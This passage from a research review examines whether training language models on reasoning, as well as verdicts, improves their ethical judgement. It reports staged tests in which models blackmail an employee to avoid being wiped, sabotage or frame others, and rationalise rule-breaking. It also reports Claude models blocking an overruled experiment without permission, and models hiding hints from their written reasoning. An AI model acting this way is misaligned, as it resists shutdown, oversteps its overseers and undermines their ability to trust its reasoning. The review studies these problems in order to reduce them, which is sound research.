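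The argument is even weaker in philosophy. The good critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument explains the mistake in a few sentences, and anyone who reads it can see why the other critique fails. When the LMCA raters disagreed strongly, they discussed the case, and a rater who had missed something could revise their score. These experts can explain their judgements, so the obstacle to collecting traces from them is cost.

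The discussions between safety researchers fall in between. Baig and colleagues used transcripts to classify the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A sentence or two can clear up either problem. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise. In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty, or combined them differently. An expert can write "I don't expect this to generalise", but readers don't gain the experience behind that expectation. A large number of verdicts might teach that kind of expectation better than a written explanation.

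None of these studies compared good expert traces with verdicts alone. The judge of philosophical critiques and the financial model both improved greatly from verdicts alone, but either might have learned more if it had also been given explanations. Testing this would take a modest amount of expert time. Explaining each of the 262 scores that trained the philosophical judge would take about 130 hours at half an hour each. Writing one sentence that names the decisive flaw in each critique would take much less time, and Hong and colleagues have shown that a judge can learn from explanations that short. The safety researchers already wrote notes on the proposals they scored.

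The test should also include subjects absent from training, since Shi and colleagues found that rationales helped more on held-out tasks than on trained ones. A judge trained only on verdicts might therefore match one trained on explanations at rating more critiques in ethics and decision theory, but do worse at rating research proposals.

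## Ethical decisions: training on reasons as well as conduct

In ethics, Anthropic came closer to testing what good reasons add to verdicts than those studies of expert judgement did. It trained copies of its Claude Sonnet 4 model on examples of good conduct that contained different amounts of ethical deliberation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reported that the deliberation made a large difference.

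The researchers measured the difference with fictional dilemmas. In the best known, the model reads and sends a company's email, with instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can accept the decision, object to it, or threaten to expose the affair. Two other tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. The researchers' figures are average rates of misconduct across all three tests.

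### The same refusals, with more deliberation

The researchers first trained the model on examples of its own good behaviour. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas much like the tests, and used an LLM judge to select about 10,000 responses in which the assistant turned down the unethical option. This training reduced the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then added instructions to the prompt while the model was writing its responses, and removed those instructions before training. The most effective instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers again kept only responses that showed good conduct, but these contained more discussion of the model's values and obligations. Misconduct fell to about 3%.

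| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misconduct, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Staged dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Staged dilemmas, good conduct with ethical deliberation | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The number of examples doesn't explain the gap between 15% and 3%, because some of the measurements gave similar results when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts. But the comparison is between a little ethical deliberation and a lot, because the first dataset wasn't a label-only control. In one sample from it, an AI that inspects damaged boats could sabotage a rival system. The AI analyzes the situation at length, and near the end rejects sabotage because that would compromise its integrity. In a sample from the second dataset,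 an AI that could falsify performance data spends most of its response discussing its obligations.

The added instructions may also have improved the conduct itself. The model turned down the unethical option in every response in both datasets, but telling it to be transparent and to speak up about unjust rules might have made it raise its objections more openly. Kutasov and colleagues don't report results for a copy of the model trained on equally long but irrelevant deliberation, so length could also account for part of the gain.

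The deliberation was an explanation in the visible response, not a reasoning trace in the usual sense, because the researchers had switched off the model's thinking mode. But an explanation that comes before an action can influence that action as a trace would.

The researchers also published excerpts of model responses from the blackmail test. Before training, a typical model called blackmail an "ethical gray area" and went ahead, because a wipe would end its ability to serve its goal. After training on the advice data in the last row of the table, a model listed five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and accepted the wipe as a legitimate company decision. Both responses identified the threat as blackmail but gave that fact very different weight. The trained model also raised points that the other had left out, such as Kyle's privacy. The excerpts were selected, so they can't show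 how common either difference was.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. For instance, a security architect at a power grid explains that automatic defences need human approval if they might affect more than 10% of the network. The company made this rule after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the delay that approval causes. The architect asks what the threshold should be.

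Claude declines to name a number. It suggests automatic action where the effects are small and reversible, human approval where they could be serious, and a faster approval process. It adds that a mistake would do more harm during a heat wave than on a mild spring night, and leaves the decision to the company's engineers, executives and possibly regulators.

About 3 million tokens of such conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of staged dilemmas. The result depended heavily on the quality of the replies. In the last step of data production, Claude reread each conversation beside the relevant part of Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026), a detailed description of the values and behaviour the company wants, and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, barely below the rate without any of this training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved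 the users' questions raised misconduct only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

So training on ethical advice changed the model's conduct only when the replies were good. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the dataset teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. But the rewriting improved both the reasons and the recommendations, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

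The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a held-out test, an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which looks for many kinds of misconduct. It did better than models trained on the smaller and larger sets of staged dilemmas. Training on the staged dilemmas had not reduced misconduct on this assessment, even though the larger set was full of ethical deliberation, so deliberation alone didn't produce transfer. The advice data differed from the staged dilemmas in its variety, its distance from the test and the final rewriting, and any of these could explain its advantage.

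Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on staged dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have had perfect scores on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic changed much else between those models, so the improvement is only weak evidence for the effect of training on reasons.

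### Explaining the values first

A developer can also teach the reasons separately from the conduct. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, published the same week, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between a model's general training and its training on good behaviour. In this stage, the model learns to predict varied AI-written documents that discuss its "model spec", a statement of how it should behave and why. It then trains on conversations in which an assistant behaves that way.

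The documents in this stage describe the model's values in general terms, and the model has to apply them to later examples by itself. Unlike trace supervision, this stage never shows the model the steps from a particular question to its answer.

Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The conversations were consistent with both explanations, and the documents seemed to determine which one each copy applied to new topics.

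The researchers then tried the method on staged dilemmas like Anthropic's and compared it with deliberative alignment. That method, described in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), gives a model the relevant safety rules in its prompt and has it write traces that refer to them. It then removes the rules and trains the model on the traces and answers. RL follows, using a scorer that can see the rules. Li and colleagues reproduced only the SFT stage, so their comparison covers only part of deliberative alignment.

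| Average misconduct | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| SFT on traces and answers | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents and then SFT without traces also beat SFT with traces on both models. Reasons can therefore improve a model's conduct even when it never sees them worked through before an answer. The documents had an advantage in this test, however, because the spec behind them addressed fear of termination and arguments that the end justifies the means, which are the motives the dilemmas bring out.

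The advantage shrank as SFT data grew. With up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B trained on traces came close to zero misconduct, about the same as the version also trained on the documents. Li and colleagues estimate that the documents reduce the SFT data a model needs by a factor of 10 to 60, but that estimate doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents.

The researchers also tested whether adding reasons to rules works better than adding more detailed rules. Three specs had the same five rules. One stated them plainly, one added the reasons behind them, and one added detailed sub-rules, with the same total length as the version with reasons. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the reasons did more to reduce "policy misuse", a kind of motivated reasoning in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to excuse a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20% to 2% with reasons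 and to 12% with sub-rules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with reasons and to 2% with sub-rules.

Later work gives only partial support to the idea that documents change what a model learns from examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) repeated the cheese experiment as closely as possible on six models. Documents that praise American things may make a model more pro-American directly, or they may change what the model learns from the cheese conversations. If, hypothetically, those conversations raised pro-American answers by 2 points in a model that hadn't been trained on the documents and by 10 points in one that had, the extra 8 points would be evidence of the second effect. The replication found strong evidence of the first effect but only weak evidence of the second, and the results varied a lot between models.

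Two other companies have tried related methods. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents and advice-style conversations. The conversations improved the model's behaviour on all four held-out safety tests, and the documents improved it on most. Early versions trained on documents could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

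OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports less favourable evidence. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 230,000 documents describing AIs that made the right choice in fictional scenarios and explaining why they avoided the alternative. After further training in mathematics, code and other reasoning, the model behaved no better as an agent than a copy that hadn't been trained on the documents. A copy trained on stories of AIs that chose wrongly did about as well. The result doesn't contradict the one from Li and colleagues, because the documents described fictional AIs rather than the model's own values, and no training on good behaviour followed. But it does suggest that training on descriptions of good reasons isn't enough.

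### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

The staged tests record what a model did but can't show how well it reasoned. *MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning directly. It has 1,000 moral scenarios in which either a person wants advice or an AI must act. For each scenario, a moral philosophy expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. There are 23,018 criteria in all.

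Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). An LLM judge reads the model's trace and decides which criteria the trace meets. Each criterion met raises or lowers the score in proportion to its weight. A trace gets full marks only if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one.

The score doesn't depend on which side the reasoning takes. As a check, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios, and the two groups scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. The benchmark can therefore score reasoning without treating one answer to a dilemma as correct, although it still depends on the experts' views of what matters and how much.

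These are the average shares of criteria that 14 reasoning models satisfied:

| Type of criterion | Average |
|---|---|
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 50.1% |
| Integrating considerations and justifying trade-offs | 47.9% |

Models did worst at weighing considerations against each other, though only slightly worse than at noticing them. (The paper's text gives a lower average for these trade-offs, 41.5%, which doesn't match its scores for individual models.) In a scenario about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to see that if relying on a tutor weakened students' independent thinking, their results in upcoming tournaments could suffer. Claude Opus 4.1 often described the considerations in a detached way and promised a balanced compromise without working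 one out.

Skill at mathematics or code did not predict these scores. Correlations between *MoReBench* and four other benchmarks, including a mathematics competition and a programming test, ranged from −0.245 to 0.216. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was very strong at both, met only 26.9% of the criteria on trade-offs.

This is weaker evidence against transfer than it may seem. With 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.7. The scores also depend on what a model writes down. In several families, a smaller model outscored the largest one, perhaps because it had to spell out more of its reasoning. Closed models such as Gemini usually provide only summaries of their traces, which could lower their scores. Most importantly, these comparisons are between finished models. To find out whether mathematical training improves moral reasoning, researchers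 would need to score the same model before and after such training.

### Training on moral reasoning

If formal skill doesn't carry over, a developer could train on moral reasoning directly, but would need a way to tell good reasoning from bad. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) solved this by narrowing the task to judging a dilemma from the point of view of a described character, whose priorities determine whether the right answer is "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

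In one case, an Oregon fire chief let off-duty firefighters take wood from trees they had cut down, and an ethics commission reprimanded him. The character cares about ethics in public service but also believes in forgiving honest mistakes. The question is whether the character would accept punishing the chief, and the expected answer is "ambiguous". An untrained model selected ten relevant principles but discussed only two, both about upholding standards, and answered "yes".

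The training method, called MET-D, has four steps:

1. A larger model writes dilemmas and characters, each with a known answer.
2. The model in training picks the relevant principles from a list of 37, such as duties, rights and care for particular people.
3. It reasons from those principles to an answer.
4. The researchers keep only the reasoning that reached the right answer, and train the model on it.

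The method raised macro-F1 by an average of 3.71 points across three small models on the researchers' own six-language benchmark, and raised scores by 4.23 points on a second benchmark with a different format. On a third, one of the models got worse because it had become too likely to give definite answers. The main comparisons don't include a model trained on the same answers without the reasoning, so training on the answers alone might have produced much of the gain.

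In English, the trained model used 61% of the principles it had selected, up from 52% before training. But Lee and colleagues found cases in which it mentioned more principles without weighing them against each other. Filtering by the final answer can't prevent this, because a response that lists principles and then reaches the right verdict by chance still passes. The task also specifies how much each principle should count, through the character's priorities. A model could therefore become good at applying priorities it is given without getting better at deciding what should matter most.

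### Better weighing or a firmer disposition?

A model can pass the blackmail test by weighing its goal against Kyle's privacy and the company's right to replace it, and concluding that the goal matters less. It can also pass because it has learned never to threaten people, whatever else is at stake. The staged tests don't distinguish between these, because the unethical option is wrong in every scenario and both lead the model to reject it. Training on long mathematical traces made models more willing to help with harmful requests, perhaps by teaching them the opposite disposition, to help regardless of the harm.

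The clearest evidence that good conduct and good judgement do not always occur together comes from a September 2026 experiment in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026). Singh used RL to train models on a game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other, rewarding one copy for moral actions and another for moral reasoning, as scored by an LLM judge. Singh then gave the models moral choices under a persona attack, an instruction to take on a character with other values, which pushed them towards selfish choices.

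The models' choices received scores from 0 to 1, with higher scores for worse conduct. The table gives the average increase under attack for Gemma-2-27B, across 205 scenarios and five training runs:

| Reward | Increase in bad conduct under attack |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.175 |
| Random | 0.168 |
| Moral actions | 0.045 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.030 |

A quarter of the training games for all three trained copies included persona attacks, so exposure to them explains almost none of the gain. One kind of attack, role-play as a named fictional character, still worked on both morally trained copies, though less well than before.

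Rewarding reasoning did slightly better than rewarding actions. But the model already cooperated in over 95% of rounds, so the reward for actions rarely applied, while the judge scored every attempt. In an earlier comparison without attacks during training, the two rewards produced similar increases, 0.031 and 0.032. These results provide little evidence that the reasoning itself was what mattered.

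The models trained with moral rewards became firmer under pressure but worse at judging everyday cases. Their accuracy on 200 simple moral questions, such as whether an action was wrong, fell from 78% to 66.5% with either moral reward, while training on the game's ordinary payoffs left it at 77.5%. Singh checked that the models were still answering in the right form, so the drop came from changes in the answers themselves. A stylised game is a narrow basis for moral training, and richer data such as Anthropic's might not cause the same drop.

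Google DeepMind's researchers ran into the same problem on a smaller scale. They wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote examples in which it did. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" According to Google DeepMind, a dataset containing only situations that call for a trait teaches a model to show that trait everywhere. A dataset of dilemmas in which caution is always the right answer could likewise teach a model to be cautious everywhere.

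Current Claude models do not always defer to people, however. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, staged a case in which an AI company is about to train away a model's ability to report on its own states. The AI agent running the experiment has already objected on welfare grounds, and the team has overruled it. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 5 of 20. Both told the team each time. They seem to have given the welfare concern more weight than the team's authority, while still refusing to deceive anyone. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would cause trouble, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. They also had no versions of the models trained without reasons for comparison, so the interventions may have another cause.

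A developer may want a model to have a firm disposition against blackmail, since a model that reconsiders the question each time could eventually meet an argument that persuades it. A firm disposition is less useful to the security architect, whose question has no answer that is right in every case. A fairer test of whether a model weighs considerations would change one decisive fact, as Kang and colleagues did with criminal cases. The email scenario could have two versions, one in which the company's leaders have approved the wipe and one in which Kyle is acting alone against their orders. A model that weighs the considerations should accept the wipe in the first version and alert the leaders in the second, without threatening Kyle in either. A model that has learned only to comply, or only to avoid blackmail, has no reason to treat the two versions differently.

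## Whether the written steps produce the verdict

A model that accepts an approved wipe and reports an unauthorised one has responded to the facts of the case, but it may have reached its verdict before writing anything. Higher scores after training on traces don't rule this out, because training changes the whole model, including what it can work out before it writes the first word. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, for instance, the best models had been trained on rationales but answered more accurately without writing one.

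### How much one step changes the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's causal importance by the change it makes to the probability of the final answer:

importance = P(answer, given the text so far and the step) − P(answer, given the text so far)

Suppose the hiring model has listed the facts about both applicants. Researchers let it finish its response 50 times from that point, and it picks the more experienced applicant 30 times, or 60%. They then add its next step, "a lukewarm reference is a warning sign", and let it finish another 50 times. If it now picks that applicant 15 times, or 30%, the importance of the step for that choice is 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30. A step that leaves the figure at 60% has an importance of zero, even if it sounds thoughtful.

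Du and colleagues applied the measure to small Qwen3 models, mostly on mathematics. In one geometry problem, the model checked for a mistake twice, in steps that read much alike. The first time it checked the problem setup, and the probability of its eventual answer didn't change. The second time it checked the coordinates of point A and found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

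An estimate from 50 attempts can easily be 7 percentage points off, so the researchers looked for lasting jumps across neighbouring steps. They counted a step as consequential only if they were 95% sure it had moved the probability by more than 10 points. With thinking mode off, about 2% of the smallest model's steps qualified.

Reading a trace is a poor way to find those steps. Du and colleagues trained models to pick them out from the text. These models reached about half of the best score that noise in the data allowed for responses with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% of it for responses with right answers. The checking model that Saha and colleagues used to reward reasoning about harmful images also worked from the text, so it may have rewarded steps that made no difference.

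A step with no measured importance can still be necessary. A capable model that evaluates a logical expression will almost always work out each part correctly, so no single step changes the probability of a right answer, yet the model might fail if it had to skip the steps. Du and colleagues make this point, and it weakens another of their conclusions. The right answer was likely from the first step to the last in 61% of responses with thinking mode on, up from 24% with it off. They infer that thinking mode helps because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But the probability at the start allows for everything the model has yet to write. Its average over all responses equals the model's accuracy, so anything that raises accuracy must also raise that average.

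### Verdicts that come before the reasons

The same study includes a small test of moral judgement on 100 cases from Scruples, a collection of personal anecdotes. In each case, a strong majority of readers thought the author was in the wrong. The researchers asked Qwen3-1.7B for its verdict with and without a hint that the author was not in the wrong.

| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
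| Verdicts that the author was not in the wrong | 37% | 95% |
| Responses with at least one consequential step | 58% | 15% |

With the hint, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but in most cases no step changed the likely verdict. Those steps were probably unnecessary, since the model had adopted a verdict that it mostly rejected on its own. Even without the hint, 42% of the responses had no step that changed the likely verdict. The model is very small, and a larger one might be harder to sway.

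Other evidence suggests that a hint can settle the answer before a model starts writing. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave several model families multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. The models often switched to that option and wrote a justification that never mentioned the hint. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers of a model's internal activity, that could predict this rationalising before the first word of the trace.

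A hint can shift a model's answer even when its source isn't credible. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told small models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular option was correct. One model reasoned, "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is." The hint added a roughly constant amount to the log-odds of the suggested answer, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). If that amount were 2, a 25% chance would rise to 71% and a 90% chance to 98.5%. A hint therefore changes the probability most when the model is unsure, as it often will be on a judgement task. The shift persisted even when the prompt warned that the source was inaccurate.

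Written steps may also become less necessary as models improve. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that predict text better after their general training can do more reasoning without writing it down. The two usual ways of teaching a model to reason, RL and training on text written by other models, can also make it better at controlling what its trace shows.

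### Handing the steps to another model

If the text of a trace contains useful work, another model should be able to use it. *Reasoning that Travels* tested this with three stronger models as providers of traces and four weaker ones as receivers. The researchers cut each trace into ten parts and gave the receiver the first part, then the first two, and so on. The receiver had to answer at once in one mode and could continue the reasoning first in the other.

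A complete trace brought the receivers almost up to the provider's accuracy. On competition mathematics, the receivers scored between 16% and 46% with their own reasoning and the providers between 70% and 84%, but with the provider's full trace the average gap was 0.17 points. Partial traces show what the receivers were using. In the table, the first row averages over all pairs of models and both modes. The other two rows cover only cases in which the provider was right and the receiver got the answer right at some point:

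| | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap to the provider, full trace (points) | 0.17 | 0.46 | 3.63 |
| Answering at once: first success came before the trace contained the full answer | 5.5% | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| Continuing the reasoning: first success came before the trace contained the full answer | 88.1% | – | 77.1% |

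In mathematics, receivers that had to answer at once mostly copied an answer that was already there. Receivers that could continue usually succeeded earlier, so the unfinished steps helped them. The researchers classified 494 of these partial traces. Almost exactly half had supplied a line of attack, such as a useful equation or a way of splitting the problem into cases, and almost all the rest had supplied intermediate results. (A language model did the classifying, and the researchers agreed with it on 42 of the 50 cases they checked.)

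In the logic puzzles, the answer is a grid with many entries. On average, 83% of the correct entries had already appeared when receivers that answered immediately first succeeded, compared with 38% for receivers that could continue.

On broad knowledge, the receivers already differed before they saw any of the trace, and their ranking stayed largely the same as they read more of it. Their prior knowledge mattered more than it did in mathematics. The table therefore gives no figure for continued reasoning on broad knowledge, because an early success might have nothing to do with the trace.

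None of these tasks is a judgement task, but judgement would probably resemble the knowledge questions in this respect. A receiver given half a trace about two job applicants would get the considerations in it, then weight the criteria in its own way. The experiment also doesn't show that the provider needed its own steps, because written steps can help a receiver even if the provider could have reached the answer without them.

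### Noticing a flaw and trusting the source anyway

A trace can contain the right observation without changing the verdict. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (June 2026) gave six models workplace conversations in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In one, most sources put this share at around 82%, while an analyst put it at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. With 2,400 customer accounts, a correct interval would run from about 47% to 51%, so the analyst's interval is impossibly narrow.

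The researchers measured how far a model's estimate moved from the other sources towards the analyst:

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval was "suspicious" and then chose an estimate between 52% and 55%. At 55%, its reliance on the analyst is (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or 0.82.

When the researchers showed the models only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review, every model found this flaw at least 95% of the time. In the conversation, the five models with visible traces questioned the interval in only 12% to 29% of cases. When they did question it, they still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

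Turning reasoning off made little difference to how the models treated impossible statistics. Pradhan and Goley tested three Claude models and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, and report that reliance on impossible statistics stayed within 0.03 of reliance on valid ones in every case. (Their figures for Sonnet 4.5 elsewhere in the paper differ by 0.08, which is still small.) Reasoning did affect how much the models valued a description of sound methods. For Qwen3-32B, adding such a description to valid statistics raised reliance by 0.24 with reasoning on and by 0.11 with it off. The written steps, or the extra computation that came with them, could therefore change how much a model valued the description without making it check the numbers.

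Giving models a list of the exact checks to make did help. Pradhan and Goley call the effect blanket scepticism, because Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also came to rely less on valid statistics, but their own scores are more encouraging. Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28, while its reliance on valid ones fell only from 0.68 to 0.50. The gap between reliance on valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. Telling models what to check therefore affected their verdicts, although the checklist named flaws that a real user wouldn't know about in advance.

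The study also followed one model, OLMo 3, through its training. Its score for discounting unsuitable methods rose from 0.44 after SFT to 0.61 after the last stage of RL on checkable problems, but its score for discounting impossible numbers rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. Pradhan and Goley suggest this is because such problems teach a model to reason from the numbers it is given and never to doubt them. Mathematical traces do seem to teach a model to check its own calculations, but if they are right, that habit doesn't extend to checking somebody else's evidence.

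### Learning from a teacher's actions alone

If a trace often has so little effect on the verdict, a student might not need the teacher's traces. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, November 2026) trained students on what a teacher did, with the reasoning section left empty. To preserve the student's own way of reasoning, it added a penalty for drifting from the original model on a set of responses that the student itself had written. It turned the student's thinking back on at test time.

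The student then reasoned in its own style but acted more like the teacher. These are the success rates on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out everyday tasks in simulated apps:

| Student | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Actions of Qwen3.6-27B | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | Actions of Qwen3.6-27B | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Actions of Qwen3.6-27B, with short summaries of its reasoning | 7% | 35% |
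| Qwen3-4B | Visible outputs of GPT-5.6 Luna, with the summaries its developer provides | 7% | 48% |

The smaller student more than doubled its success rate after training on the teacher's actions alone, so a model can learn a good deal of a procedure without seeing any of the reasoning behind it. Adding summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised the rate by another 17 points, more than the actions alone had. The reasoning evidently contained something that the actions didn't reveal, and a short summary was enough to pass much of it on.

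These are agent tasks, which limits what they imply about judgement. An agent that has to pay a friend back might search its messages for the amount, look up a password, log in and send the money. Its list of actions already records the intermediate steps. A hiring decision leaves only a name, which gives the student far less to learn from. The student also still reasoned at test time, so the experiment shows that it didn't need the teacher's traces, but not whether it needed its own reasoning.

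Some evidence suggests that full traces are more useful for training than summaries. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes an OpenAI test on programming and defensive security work in which student models trained on exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, after SFT and a small amount of RL. The two findings are compatible, since summaries can be more useful than actions alone and still less useful than full traces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents protecting exact traces as a safety measure, and the company also has a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying its models.

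### Learning to argue for a chosen answer

Traces may also pass on an unwanted procedure, such as motivated reasoning, which starts from the preferred answer and looks for arguments to support it. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) tested whether student models pick it up from a teacher. Earlier training had made the teacher, a variant of Qwen3.5-9B, favour gambles over guaranteed outcomes, and it sometimes rationalised its choices.

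The teacher wrote reasoning and answers for three datasets:

- dilemmas in which either option was allowed
- dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option
- a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule

As a control, the original Qwen3.5-9B also produced all three datasets. Koghuashvili then used SFT to train six copies of Qwen3.5-9B, one on each dataset from each teacher. If practice with dilemmas were enough to cause motivated reasoning, the students trained on the control's data should have shown it too.

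Students of the motivated teacher learned to rationalise breaking the rule. This also happened in two models from other families, Gemma 4 12B and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. The effect could arise even from the first dataset, where no answer broke a rule, so the teacher had nothing to excuse.

The control shows that the teacher mattered, but every student learned from reasoning and answers together, so either could have caused the effect. The answers alone might have taught the student to prefer gambles, and that preference could lead it to argue its way around a rule, perhaps with arguments it had never been shown. The models that Ren and colleagues trained on long mathematical traces began to rationalise harmful requests, although no trace had shown them how. Alternatively, the teacher's reasoning may have emphasised the possible winnings and played down the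 risk, and the student may have copied that way of arguing. Training another student on the same answers with the reasoning left empty, as Kopiczko and colleagues did with actions, would show how much of the effect the answers can produce by themselves.

A third possibility is that something less visible in the text carried the trait. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied habits that Google's Gemini had picked up during SFT, including blackmail in a staged test and confusion about dates. For some small sets of prompts, removing the prompts from the training data didn't remove the habit, but having a different teacher answer them did. One of the paper's hypotheses is subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. This requires the teacher and student to have started as the same model, so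 it could explain the Qwen students but not the Gemma and Llama ones.

The court experiment by Kang and colleagues gives clearer evidence that a model can learn a bad procedure from traces. When the teacher argued backwards from the verdicts, the trained model became less responsive to changed facts, even though the verdicts in the training data stayed the same. Teachers in several other experiments, including those on Chinese language tasks and on memes, also worked from the correct label, so their students may have learned some of the same habit.

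### The same verdict on different grounds

A model can reach the same verdict as people but give different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, August 2026) compared models with people on 500 short moral cases. Three people and seven models judged each case and, for most types of case, chose their reasons from a fixed list. The best three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the people's majority verdict in 88% to 89% of cases, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

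The people and models agreed much less about the principles involved. The researchers measured this with Jaccard overlap, the number of principles that both chose divided by the number that either chose. If a person picks harm and promise-keeping and a model picks harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3.

| Overlap in the principles chosen | Between people | Between the three best models | Between people and all models |
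|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday right and wrong | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Excuses for not doing a duty | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

These figures alone don't show that models reason differently from people, because the people hardly agreed more with one another than with the models. The consistent direction of the differences is better evidence. In questions about duties and excuses, the people most often classified the excuse as irrelevant (38% of answers), while the three best models most often classified it as morally wrong (57%). The people were also more likely to cite promise-keeping, and the models were more likely to cite harm, respect and justice.

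In one case, a driver who is supposed to pay a toll replies, "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people marked it as irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether the driver owes the toll. All the models marked it as morally wrong, a label that reflects the theft, the most striking fact in the case, but not how the theft relates to the duty to pay.

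Machidon and colleagues drew their annotators from a pool of only five people with similar cultural backgrounds. They also caution that the grounds the models gave may not be what produced their verdicts. But the stated grounds still matter when training on traces, because the student learns to reproduce them whether or not the teacher relied on them. Developers usually keep a trace if its conclusion is acceptable, as Anthropic did when it selected ethical deliberation by the conduct it led to. That filter would keep the toll-booth reasoning.

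The difference can change the verdict in another case. Someone who is supposed to walk the dog soon gives the excuse that they walked him yesterday. All three people rejected this as irrelevant. Several models rejected it as morally wrong, although there is nothing wrong with having walked a dog. One version of GaMS, a family of Slovenian models, accepted it. A filter that checked only verdicts would discard the GaMS response and keep the rejections as examples of good reasoning.
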